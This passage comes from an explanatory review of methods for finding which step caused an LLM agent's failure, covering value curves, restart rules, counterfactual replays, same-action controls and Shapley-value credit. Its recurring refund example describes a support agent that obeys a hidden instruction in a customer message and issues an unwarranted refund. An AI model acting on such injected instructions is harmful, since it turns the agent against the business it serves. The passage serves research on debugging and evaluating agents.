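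A difference of 0.25 is only one standard error at this stage, so many of these drops are noise. The schedule runs more continuations at each end of the largest drop, bringing the total at each to 32. It also uses extra continuations to find the point of no return and to test steps that model judges had labeled as mistakes. A run takes 331 continuations on average: 111 for screening, 35 for narrowing down, 72 for confirmation, 58 for the point of no return and 55 for the judges' labels.

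The largest of several noisy drops tends to be exaggerated by chance, so it usually shrinks when it is measured again for confirmation. In many runs, it shrank so much that a different, unconfirmed drop became the largest. As a result, only 13 of the 47 largest drops have at least 32 continuations at both ends.

Shen and colleagues then fit a line to the estimates that may stay level or fall but never rise. Without this step, random ups and downs would look like many separate losses, and almost every failure would appear gradual. In a test on 2,000 simulated curves, the fitted line correctly distinguished sudden from gradual failures 92% of the time, compared with 49% for the unfitted estimates.

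The drawback is that the fitted line can't show when a step helped. The raw estimates rise by at least 0.25 somewhere on 33 of the 47 curves, but only two of these rises are clearly larger than chance would explain. One is the recovery in the Django run between steps 60 and 70. The fitted line flattens it, which hides the fact that those ten steps temporarily raised the run's chance of success.

### Sudden collapses and gradual losses

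To describe the shape of a failure, Shen and colleagues divide the largest drop on the fitted line by the sum of all the drops. They call the failure a *cliff* if the largest drop makes up at least half of the total, and *erosion* otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. In the median run, the largest drop made up 39% of the total.

A run on Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, shows a cliff. At step 24 the agent decided that a security fix in Python explained the fault it was investigating, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. The agent succeeded in 6 of 16 continuations started before step 25 and in 2 of 24 started after it. In a run on SymPy, by contrast, the agent's chance of success fell over more than twenty steps. At step 7 it formed the idea that a function for simplifying fractions was producing invalid numbers. It still succeeded in 20 of 32 continuations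 from there, but its chance of success fell as it pursued the idea. The largest drop accounted for only a fifth of the loss.

A failure can count as a cliff even when little was lost. In one Django run, a single drop made up the whole loss, but the fitted value at the start was only 0.05. Four of the 17 cliffs began at 0.12 or less, although the agent had solved each of those tasks in two of its first eight attempts. Eight attempts are too few to reliably identify tasks with mixed results.

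The largest drop tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Some bias towards early steps is expected, because value lost early can't be lost again later. Still, if most losses came from bad edits, few of the largest drops would come before the first edit.

In 81% of cases the action at the largest drop was a read, such as opening or searching a file, which is only slightly more than reads' share of all steps (75%). Edits accounted for only 6% of the largest drops. Shen and colleagues suggest that the damage often comes from what the agent concludes after a read, not from the read itself. The four runs they examined closely support this, since the largest drop usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. But four runs are too few to show how common this is.

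A repeat of the study used a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, in the same harness and on the same tasks. This agent solved 34% of its runs and was more erratic, with two to six successes on 44 tasks. The new curves covered 60 failed runs and took 20,720 continuations. The results were similar, with 20 cliffs, 40 erosions and a median position of 27% for the largest drop.

This agent, however, used up its remaining steps without finishing in 58% of its continuations, compared with 31% for the main agent. Shen and colleagues had set 35% as the most they would accept. This agent's curves therefore mix the effects of bad decisions and too few steps even more than the main agent's do. Both models also belong to the same family, so the similar results are weaker evidence than results from a more different agent would be.

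### Why the exact step is hard to find

Shen and colleagues tested how reliably their schedule would find the largest drop if they ran it again. They treated each fitted line as the truth and replaced every continuation with a simulated coin toss weighted by the fitted probability. They ran the schedule 20 times for each of the 47 runs, leaving out the tests of the judges' labels. The schedule found the right step in only 28% of these repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%.

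Noise is one cause, since even with 32 continuations on each side, an estimated drop of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.11. The schedule also picks the largest of several estimated drops, each with a similar error, so it will often pick a slightly smaller drop by chance. Large drops are much easier to locate. On simulated drops of at least 0.4, the schedule came within one step of the right answer 94% of the time, but most real drops were smaller than that.

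Gradual failures also have a problem that more sampling would not fix. If a run's chance of success falls in six similar drops, one of them would still be the largest even with perfect measurements, but blaming the failure on that step would be misleading. The schedule found the exact step in 39% of repetitions for sudden failures (cliffs) and 22% for gradual ones (erosions).

A version of the schedule with fewer screening points used 230 continuations instead of 276 and found the exact step just as often. Dropping the confirmation stage cut the number to 147, but the rate of finding the exact step fell to 16%.

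The 28% measures only whether the schedule would find the same step again. The fitted line treated as the truth is itself estimated from a limited number of continuations, so nobody knows how often the schedule finds the step with the largest true drop.

### The point of no return

Finding a point of no return only requires checking whether the value at a given step is very low, not which drop was the largest. Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest step from which the 95% upper bound on the value stays at or below 0.15. With no successes in 24 continuations, the bound is 0.10, which is below the threshold, but a single success raises it above 0.15.

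The schedule starts at the first screening point with no successes and runs more continuations from there. If the bound falls below 0.15, it searches backwards for the earliest step where the bound is also below 0.15. The schedule found a point of no return in all 47 runs. On the simulated curves, it found one on every curve that fell to zero and none on those that stayed level.

Shen and colleagues argue that this makes the point of no return more robust than the step with the largest drop. The argument is reasonable, because a run of 24 failures is clear evidence of a low value, while the order of several similar drops can depend on a few lucky continuations. But their repetitions don't show how far the point of no return would move if the schedule ran again, because they scored only the location of the largest drop.

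The results also contain at least one error. They list step 76 as the point of no return in a run on Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, but the agent succeeded in 4 of 8 continuations from step 94 and in all 8 from step 96. Its chances had either recovered or never been as low as the earlier sample suggested. The schedule can miss this because it searches backwards from a point with no successes and doesn't require new tests of the later steps.

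The median distance between the largest drop and the point of no return was 2 steps for cliffs and 13 for erosions. When a run fails gradually, there may therefore be a fair amount of time to rescue it after the worst single step.

### What a restart is worth

These curves can help developers decide when to abandon a run and start again. A fresh run has the same chance of success as any other attempt, except that it must finish in the remaining steps. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step where this chance exceeds the value of continuing by at least 0.10. In the scikit-learn run, for example, the chance of success collapsed at step 19, but a fresh run could still use the remaining 81 steps.

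They estimated what different rules would achieve on a random run of the tasks in the study.

| When to restart | Success rate, main agent | Success rate, weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| At the largest drop | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Always at step 50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

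The fixed rules do badly because they abandon runs that would have succeeded. By step 50, a fresh run also has too little time left.

The comparison is unfair to the fixed rules, however, because Shen and colleagues assumed that the rules based on measured values would never restart a run that was going to succeed. They made this assumption because they had curves only for failed runs. A real controller would sometimes restart a run that would have succeeded, since the outcome isn't known in advance.

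They also ran real restarts, which give better evidence. Of the 47 runs, 30 had a restart point. For each of these, they ran eight fresh attempts, limited to the steps left in the original run. The attempts succeeded 39% of the time. The prediction from the first eight runs of each task was 45%, and the estimate for continuing was 26%.

In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting there is the same as continuing, so any apparent advantage must be sampling error. In these 13 runs, 27 of the 104 fresh attempts succeeded, or 26%, close to the average estimate of 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, 66 of 136 fresh attempts succeeded, or 49%, against an estimated 25% for continuing. The advantage of restarting after some work had gone wrong was therefore larger than it appears when all 30 runs are combined.

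The 25% figure is probably a little too low, because the rule tends to select steps whose estimated value is, by chance, below the true value. That bias is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. In the scikit-learn run, seven of eight fresh attempts succeeded, while the estimated value of continuing was zero.

No one would run hundreds of continuations to decide whether to restart a single run, because trying the task again several times would take less compute. These results are still useful because they show how much a controller could gain if it could estimate the value accurately with little compute. *Divergent Paths* (2026), for instance, estimates the value from the history of the current run and a small set of finished runs of the same task.

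### Where restarting doesn't work

Researchers can only restart runs they can rebuild. Shen and colleagues rebuilt 70 of the 94 runs they tried, or 74%. The failures usually came from commands whose output changes each time, such as those that print random tokens or list items in an unpredictable order. In the median case, the first mismatch appeared at step 17.

The missing runs are not a random sample, because replay worked for 90% of the runs that had reached the step limit but only 60% of the longer runs in which the agent had submitted a patch. If agents fail differently when they use commands with unpredictable output, the curves would not show it.

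These agents worked in containers with no network connection, which made replay far easier than for many other agents. An agent that books flights or sends emails changes things outside its own computer. Running its commands again could make a second booking, and researchers cannot undo an email's effect on its recipient. A live website may also have changed since the original run. Researchers can replace such services with simulated ones, but then they measure the agent's chance of success in the simulation.

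Even inside a container, some continuations don't produce a usable result. Shen and colleagues excluded 178 continuations that used too much memory or otherwise crashed, and replaced them with new ones. Most came from one task where an obvious but wrong fix creates an endless loop. Excluding these failures can make the agent's chance of success on that task look higher than it was.

Tasks that the agent never solves need a different approach, such as letting a stronger agent continue from each step. Its success rate might show where the original run became hard to rescue, but the values would measure the stronger agent's chance of success rather than the original agent's. Tasks that the agent nearly always solves produce few failures to study. The main agent solved 16 of the tasks in seven of eight attempts, which left only 16 failures. A developer may want to understand an unusual failure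 on a routine task, and the chance of success would start high enough for a large drop to be visible. Collecting enough of these failures would take many more runs.

The curves cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often a drop of a given size leads to failure, or which actions tend to help the agent recover. In a failed run, the chance of success has to fall from its starting value to zero by the end, so a large drop is unsurprising. Successful runs may contain drops of the same size from which the agent recovered. Kaur and colleagues warn that an apparently successful run can include accidental recoveries after mistakes.

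## Replacing one action and comparing what follows

A value curve shows where an agent's chance of success fell, but not what would have happened if it had taken a different action. For example, the agent chose its own next action in each attempt restarted just before step 6 of the Matplotlib run, so those attempts don't show how often it would have succeeded after searching for the right class.

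To find out how much a step contributed, a researcher has to rebuild the situation just before it, execute a different action, and let the agent finish the task. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of Q(h, a′), the chance of success after the replacement action a′. The credit assigned to the original step depends on which replacement the researcher chooses and what they compare the result with.

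### Choosing the replacement

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five ways to intervene at a step: asking the agent to choose again from the same history, forcing a particular action, replacing the tool's response, editing the history, and handing the rest of the run to another model. Choosing again, or *redrawing*, may produce the same action. It measures how much the outcome depended on chance in that choice.

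To force an action, someone has to specify it. A developer might want to try a particular alternative, such as running the tests before submitting a patch. The action might also come from a person or model that already has access to the right answer.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such corrections to label failed runs of multi-agent systems. DeepSeek-R1 receives the whole run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it writes a corrected action that changes the original as little as possible and doesn't reveal the full solution. The system then continues from the corrected action. If the system succeeds, that step gets the label "decisive" and the search stops. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1 moves on to the next step.

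Zhang and colleagues also create failures from successful runs. They corrupt the action at a randomly chosen step and let the system continue. If the run now fails, they label the corrupted step as decisive.

The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs, which the researchers used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the decisive step in a failed run. They tested it on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs labeled by people, without showing it the correct answers. It identified the right step in 20.7% of the runs in one part of the benchmark and 37.3% in the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model, scored 19.0% and 38.8%.

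### One step, three credits

In a hypothetical example, an agent handles refund requests. At step 3, it opens the company's refund policy from a list containing an old and a current version. The old version is listed first, and the agent opens it 95% of the time. The agent handles 10% of requests correctly after opening the old version and 90% after opening the current one. In one failed run, it opened the old version.

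| Replacement for step 3 | Chance of success | Gain over repeating the original action (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses again | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| A named alternative: search all documents for "refund" | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| A correction from outside: open the current version | 0.90 | +0.80 |

The 0.14 is the agent's usual average, 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, and the 0.50 is an assumption. With redraws, the step looks almost harmless because the agent habitually opens the old policy. A researcher would need more than 500 continuations on each side to distinguish 0.14 from 0.10. With the correction from outside, the step looks like the main cause of the failure.

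The 0.04 shows that this run was only slightly unluckier than the agent's other runs. The 0.40 shows a developer how much a specific change to the agent's instructions might help. The 0.80 shows how much the outcome depends on opening the right document, which is a reason to look for a fix at this step.

A correction from outside can also use information that the agent had no way to get. If nothing in the list showed which policy was current, the agent could only have guessed which one to open. The analyzer could pick the right one only because it had access to the answer. A large gain from its correction is therefore weak evidence that the agent made an error.

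### Repeating the original action as a control

A success after a replacement doesn't show that the replacement helped, because the agent might have succeeded anyway on a second try. The control is a *same-action rerun*, in which the researcher goes back to the same point, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue afresh. With K continuations on each side, the estimated effect of replacing action a_t with a′ is

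effect = (successes after a′) / K − (successes after a_t) / K.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use this formula with K = 5 to score the repairs that models propose. On average, the score equals Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a_t), the difference between the two actions' chances of success.

Comparing the replacement only with the original failed run ignores how often the agent would succeed if it continued again from the original action. Suppose the agent succeeds in 35% of continuations after the replacement and 30% after the original action. The replacement raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, but a comparison with the failed run would credit it with 35. Even a replacement that lowered the success rate would get positive credit, as long as some continuations succeeded.

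This can be misleading, as in the Django run that had recovered by step 70 but still failed. If a researcher had replaced step 71 with almost any harmless command, the agent would very probably have succeeded. A method that compared the new outcome with the original failure would attribute the failure to step 71, regardless of what the agent had done there.

AgenTracer can make this error because it continues the run only once after each correction and compares the result with the original failure. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of recovering from any early step, even if the correction is useless. The search would then stop within the first five steps 67% of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, and its labels would tend to mark steps that are too early.

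*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a step full credit if any of three proposed corrections turns the failure into a success. With the same 20% chance of recovery, a step would get full credit 49% of the time even if all three corrections were useless. In three of the paper's four benchmarks, a model predicts the result of each correction rather than the agent continuing the task, so prediction errors could also affect the credits.

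The control matters more when the agent would often recover anyway. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs on web tasks by three multi-agent systems. Restarting each task from the beginning, with no guidance and up to three attempts, fixed only 6.9% of the failures. On tasks this hard, the original failure is a fairly good stand-in for the control. But in the restart experiment by Shen and colleagues, who chose tasks with mixed results, fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time.

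Success was also unstable. Luan and colleagues repeated the tasks from 54 successful runs three times each at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. This is a problem for labels made by corrupting successful runs, because a system that fails after the corruption might have failed without it. A fair test would also rerun the original action at the same step and check how often the system still succeeds.

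Luan and colleagues also tested two common repair methods, in which the system reflects on its failed answer or receives criticism from another agent before trying again. Reflection fixed 4.3% of the failures and criticism fixed 3.7%, both less than trying again with no feedback. Without that comparison, both methods would have looked mildly helpful.

Some of the apparent repairs were lucky guesses. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. In an unguided attempt, the AI gave the accepted answer, 30%, but wrote that it had relied on general historical patterns because it had not found the weather records.

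Their own method did much better. It checks each run for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or unresolved errors, goes back to the suspicious step, and adds an instruction based on what it found. One such intervention fixed 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 1.3% for one at the last step, neither of which included an instruction based on signs of trouble. As Luan and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing the step from the effect of the instruction. Restarting at the same suspicious step without the instruction would have separated them.

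Rerunning the original action under the same conditions as the replacement also makes a fault in the replay less likely to look like an effect of the replacement, as long as the fault affects both runs equally. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, for example, Wikipedia returned an error for too many requests, although it had answered normally in the original run. Running more continuations wouldn't help by itself, because averaging can't remove a systematic shift in the results (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026).

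### Why irrelevant early steps seem to matter

To find the step that caused a failure, one might redraw each step in turn and see how often the agent then succeeds. Shah points out that the agent also makes all its choices after the redrawn step again. An early step that had nothing to do with the failure can then seem important, because redrawing it gives the agent another chance at the step that did matter.

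Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Suppose it falls for such a message in 30% of its runs. Redrawing the decision avoids the refund 70% of the time. Redrawing the harmless lookup does too, because the agent then makes the decision afresh. Redrawing the step that issues the refund changes nothing, because the agent has already decided to give it.

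Shah compares each redraw with the original run, in which the refund went out. By this measure, the lookup and the decision both have an effect of 0.70. To separate them, he takes the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which he calls the *point of commitment*. Here that step is the decision, which is correct.

A same-action rerun also solves this problem without a special rule. If the agent repeats the original lookup and continues, it avoids the refund 70% of the time, the same as after a redraw, so the lookup's effect is zero. If it repeats the original decision, it never avoids the refund, so the decision's effect is still 0.70.

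The two comparisons can disagree, as in the earlier invented run where an agent read the right file but adopted a wrong diagnosis. That run failed, so the effect of a redraw compared with it is the success rate after the redraw.

| Step | Success after a redraw | Success after repeating the action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reads the right file | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 2: adopts a wrong diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
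| 3: runs a test, but the server fails | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 4: submits a patch that fails | 0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The last column is each action's advantage with the sign reversed, because redrawing the action gives the value before the step. The server fault in step 3 therefore doesn't count against the agent in this comparison.

With enough continuations, Shah's rule would pick step 4, because redrawing it still leads to success in one run in five. Yet the wrong diagnosis at step 2 reduced the agent's chance of success by twice as much as the action at step 4.

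### When the latest effective step misleads

In a failed run, the effect Shah measures at a step equals the value just before it. His rule therefore finds the last step at which the agent still had a detectable chance of success, which is close to the point of no return. This is useful for deciding when a rescue must happen, but it may be a poor guide to where the agent lost most of its chance.

In the SymPy run that failed gradually, the agent went wrong at step 7, when it formed a mistaken idea. Shen and colleagues put the point of no return at step 28, so the rule would pick a step near 28, about twenty steps after that idea.

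The step the rule picks also depends on how many continuations one runs. With 20 continuations, a 95% bootstrap interval (a range found by repeatedly resampling the results) excludes zero only if at least four succeed. In the Matplotlib run, no continuation from just after step 6 succeeded, which suggests that the rule should pick step 6. But Shen and colleagues found one success in 16 continuations from step 17. If the true chance of success from step 17 is about 6%, a test with several hundred continuations would detect it, and the rule would pick a step after 17, even further from the step where most of the chance was lost.

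Tasks with guessable answers cause another problem. If a question has only two possible answers, redrawing the final answer will often produce the right one, even when the agent has gathered no useful evidence. The rule would then pick the final answer in almost every failed run.

This method works better when one choice irreversibly settles the outcome. Shah tested it on an artificial three-step process of this kind, and it found the right step, but he reports no tests on real agent failures with known causes. He acknowledges that each measured effect includes later random choices, and suggests using the same random draws in both branches to isolate a step's direct effect. That is difficult once the agent's histories diverge. When a failure requires two mistakes together, he uses Shapley values to divide credit between them.

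### Correcting predictions with a few replays

Replaying the task twice for every action, once with the original action and once with an alternative, takes too much compute for routine use in training. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead predict the credit for every action and replay only a random selection to correct the predictions.

Their agents answer questions that require facts from several passages. For example, to find where a museum's founder was born, the agent must find one passage that names the founder and another that gives her birthplace. The agent can search, read a passage, check a claim against the text, or give its final answer. A run succeeds only if the agent gives the right answer and identifies all the supporting passages.

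For each action, a model predicts a credit d between −1 and 1. The system then replays the action with a known probability q. In a replay, it restores the tools to their earlier state and runs the original action and an alternative, each followed by a fresh continuation. The difference in final score, D, is −1, 0 or 1. The estimated credit is

Δ̂ = d + (S/q)(D − d),

where S is 1 if the system replayed the action and 0 if it didn't. An action without a replay keeps its predicted credit. An action with a replay gets a correction, which is larger if replays of that kind are rare.

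Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the replay probability is 0.25, and a replay would give D = 1. The estimate stays at 0.2 three times in four and becomes 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 one time in four. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1, which equals D. The correction therefore removes the prediction's bias, even if the prediction is poor.

Individual estimates can still be very noisy. If σ² is the variance of D over repeated replays and Δ is the true credit, the variance of the estimate is

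σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)².

A better prediction reduces only the second term. Even with a perfect prediction, replaying only one time in ten gives ten times the variance of replaying every time. These credits are better suited to training, where errors average out over many actions, than to finding the cause of a single failure.

The alternative action must depend only on the history, not on the action the agent took. If the alternative were always slightly worse than the agent's action, every action would get positive credit, and training would reinforce bad actions too.

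Meng and colleagues first tested the estimates in an artificial environment where they could calculate every true credit. Over 2,000 decision points, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 after correction. They ran the replay procedure 256 times at each point, which would be impractical in training, and note that individual corrections remained noisy.

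They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives the share of questions for which the model found both the right answer and all the evidence.

| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final result, no replays | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Same amount of replay, without this correction | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| Predictions corrected by replay | 56.7% | 36.8% |

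The second row is the more useful comparison because that method had the same access to replays. A stricter test gave two methods identical replay data for a single training update. The method with corrected credits scored 0.12 points higher on HotpotQA and 0.36 higher on MuSiQue, but both 95% intervals included zero. The benefit may build up over many updates, but this test doesn't show that.

The advantage also depended on the amount of compute. At the highest level compared on MuSiQue, replaying actions with equal probability did better than choosing adaptively which actions to replay. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels from the agent's claim checker, the score on MuSiQue fell to 30.2%, almost the same as without the correction. The formula can correct a poor prediction of D, but systematic errors in D itself will still make the credit wrong.

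### Intervening at every step

Even with accurate credits, it may be unclear where help would do the most good. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this by intervening after every step except the last in 1,864 runs. Two agents, based on Gemma and Qwen models, produced the runs on three benchmarks: AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps; ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks; and WebShop, a simulated online store.

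They kept the original step, added a message after it, and let the agent continue. The message came from one of four sources: the agent's own reflection, a critic that checked its work, a stronger model that wrote the next action, or an adviser with notes on failures in other tasks. This took about 82,000 continuations, one for each combination of step and source.

In AppWorld runs that an intervention could rescue, the most helpful interventions came in the middle of the run, while the first error identified by a judge was usually in the last third. On average, intervening at a step judged incorrect improved the outcome less than intervening at one judged correct. One possible reason is that the message arrives after the error, when the damage may be hard to undo. An earlier message can steer the agent away from the error.

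The four kinds of help also worked best at different steps. When the steps within a run were ranked by how well each kind of help worked there, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.02 to 0.19. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each combination of step and help had only one continuation. Still, it fits the refund example, where a step's importance depended on what replaced it.

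Interventions could also do harm. On AppWorld runs that had originally succeeded, adding a message at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the message's source. These drops are measured against the original success, so they include failures that a rerun would have produced without any message.

Measures of the agent's uncertainty helped identify runs that would fail, but they were poor at showing where to intervene. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor that takes 14 such measures and predicts how much a message would help at each step. The monitor uses only the adviser's messages and limits how often it interrupts runs that are likely to succeed.

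On AppWorld with Gemma, the monitor trained on measured effects raised the success rate from 69.0% to 73.4% when it could look back over the completed run. The rate was 71.4% when Li and colleagues trained it instead on the chance of success without any intervention, and 71.6% when they trained it on a judge's labels of correct and incorrect steps. These gaps are about as large as the variation between different splits of the data, so they are only modest evidence that measured effects are a better training target.

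The monitor improved the average score in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing, with a mean gain of 7.8 points. Li and colleagues then subtracted the change from a *bare rewind*, in which the agent restarts from the same step without a message. On ALFWorld with Gemma, the subtraction reduced the gain from 10.7 points to 5.0 when the monitor had access to the whole run. On AppWorld with Qwen, when the monitor had to act during the run, it turned a gain of 1.1 points into a loss of 0.1.

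## Dividing credit when several actions decide together

Replacing one action at a time can mislead when two errors cause a failure only in combination. Suppose an agent filling in a tax form copies an income figure from a bank statement at step A and checks the form against the statement at step B. It copies the figure wrongly in 30% of attempts. It skips the figure in 30% of checks, whether or not the figure is right. If it checks a wrong figure, it always corrects the error. The task therefore fails only if the agent makes both errors, as it did in this run.

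### When both errors were needed

The chance that the agent makes both errors is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so it starts with a 0.91 chance of success. Once it has copied the figure wrongly, it fails only if it also skips that figure in the check, so its chance of success falls to 0.70. When it then skips the figure, the chance falls to zero. The value changes are −0.21 for A and −0.70 for B, which sum to the total change of −0.91. B gets more than three times as much blame as A only because it came second.

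Redrawing each step gives larger figures. The agent succeeds 91% of the time if it restarts from A and 70% of the time if it restarts from B. Measured against the failed run, the effects are 0.91 and 0.70. They add up to 1.61, even though the agent's chance of success before A was only 0.91, because a restart from A also gives it another chance at the check.

Correcting either error from outside would certainly have saved the run, so each error looks fully responsible. If the agent had copied the right figure, skipping the check would have done no harm, and if it had checked the figure, it would have corrected the copying error. Each step therefore has an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to 2.

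### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the steps of a run. Shah defines v(S) as the chance of failure when the steps in a set S keep their original actions and the agent redraws all the others. For the tax form, the four values are

- v(neither step) = 0.09
- v(A only) = 0.30
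- v(B only) = 0.30
- v(both steps) = 1.

We can now fix the steps at their original actions one at a time. If A comes first, fixing it raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and fixing B then raises it to 1, so A contributes 0.21 and B contributes 0.70. If B comes first, B contributes 0.21 and A contributes 0.70. The Shapley value of a step is its average contribution over all possible orders, so A and B each get (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455.

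For a run of n steps, the formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out step i, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The factor with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i.

In any order, the contributions add up to v(all steps) − v(no steps), here 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, so their averages also add up to 0.91. This property is called *efficiency*. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists two others: players who contribute equally get equal credit, and irrelevant players get none. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) notes that Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value has these three properties and a fourth, that a player's credit depends only on its own contributions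 and never falls when they rise.

Putting A first reverses the signs of the value changes. The Shapley value averages the changes from this order with those from the opposite order, which removes the advantage of coming early.

| Measure | A: wrong copy | B: skipped check | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of success | 0.21 | 0.70 | How much worse did the agent's prospects become at this step? |
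| Success after redrawing from this step onward | 0.91 | 0.70 | How often would a restart here have saved the run? |
| Success after correcting only this step | 1 | 1 | Would fixing this step alone have saved the run? |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | What is this step's share of the loss, ignoring which came first? |

The Shapley value also gives credit to an action that only made a later action matter. In the example from Li, Lee and Bareinboim, an agent chose the branch on which its last action decided the result, and then won. The choice of branch had an advantage of zero, and the last action had one of 0.5. If v(S) is the chance of winning, the Shapley values are 0.125 for the choice of branch and 0.375 for the last action.

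### Estimating it, and what it costs

Two steps require only four values of v, but 50 steps would require 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Shah therefore samples random orders. For each order, he fixes the steps one at a time, runs the agent several times after each one, and records the change in the failure rate. He also uses each order in reverse. On the tax form, whichever error comes first in one order comes second in the reverse, so each pair of orders averages 0.21 and 0.70 exactly, and the only remaining noise comes from the runs.

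He tested this on an artificial process with the same structure as the tax form, plus an irrelevant third step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, against exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and zero. They added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91, while the effects from redrawing single steps added up to more than the total. The test shows that the sampling works when the steps are few and independent, which is a much easier case than a real run.

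Dividing credit among 50 steps, using 20 orders and running the agent eight times per addition, would take about 8,000 runs, compared with the 331 continuations that Shen and colleagues used for an average value curve. The standard error of each step's credit could still be as high as 0.06. If the agent lost 1.0 over the 50 steps, the average credit would be 0.02 per step, so the estimates could identify a few large contributions but not rank the rest.

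### Holding a later action fixed

To calculate v(B only), a researcher redraws A but makes the agent repeat its original action at B. This is harmless on the tax form, because the agent can skip a figure whether or not it copied that figure correctly. In most real runs, though, later actions respond to earlier ones. If an agent first opened one file and then edited line 40, redrawing the first step might lead it to open a file with only 30 lines. The forced edit would fail, and the Shapley value would include that failure in the edit's contribution.

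Shah's support agent, which follows a hidden refund instruction in 30% of its runs, shows how much this can matter. If a researcher holds the refund step fixed, the refund goes out whatever the agent decides. The chance of a wrongful refund is 0.30 with neither step fixed and 1 with either or both fixed, so the decision and the refund step get 0.35 each. The refund step had no independent influence, and a same-action rerun gives it no blame. It gets half of the blame here because the calculation includes cases where the agent decides against a refund and then issues one anyway.

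Allowing only orders in which earlier steps come first would avoid such cases. But a single agent's run has only one such order, so each step's credit would again be its value change, which depends on timing.

### When either error would have been enough

Now suppose that A and B are two separate entries on the form. The agent gets each wrong 30% of the time, and the tax office rejects the form if either is wrong. In this run, both were wrong. Correcting only one would not have prevented the rejection, so a method that corrects one step at a time gives each error zero credit. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*.

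The agent's chance of success was 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 at the start and zero after the first wrong entry. The value changes therefore assign the whole loss of 0.49 to A and nothing to B. The Shapley value splits it equally, at 0.245 each. If the agent always got the first entry right, its success rate over many forms would rise from 49% to 70%, so the zeros do not mean that fixing one entry is pointless.

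In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) compared several methods on simulated payment systems, where messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all. The agents were fixed procedures with no language model, so a single replay showed exactly what would have happened if a message had been repaired. Sharma planted the faults, so the right answers were known. In 126 cases, two faults did harm only together, and in 70 cases either fault alone was enough to do harm.

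| Method | Correct when both faults were needed | Correct when either was enough | Average replays per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 0% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The 0% follows from the definition of the cases, as Sharma points out. The replay counts are more informative because they show that an operator who only wants to know what to repair doesn't need Shapley values. But the smallest set of repairs can leave out a cause. In one case, a merchant lost $28 because one message never arrived and another arrived out of order. Repairing either would have prevented the loss, so the smallest set contains only one of them. The Shapley value assigns $14 of the loss to each.

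In a separate sample without planted faults, the effects of single repairs did not add up to the total effect in 27.8% of the cases where faults had changed the loss. In 5.6% of those cases, no single repair had any effect, even though the faults together did. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, and nobody has measured them for language-model agents. Searching for pairs of errors would take far more replays with such agents, because each test needs many continuations. A 50-step run has 1,225 pairs of steps, so testing every pair with 32 continuations would take 39,200 continuations.

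### Causes that made no difference on their own

Lawyers often use the *but-for* test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither wrong entry on the tax form passes this test, because the other would have led to rejection anyway. Yet it would be odd to say that nothing caused the rejection.

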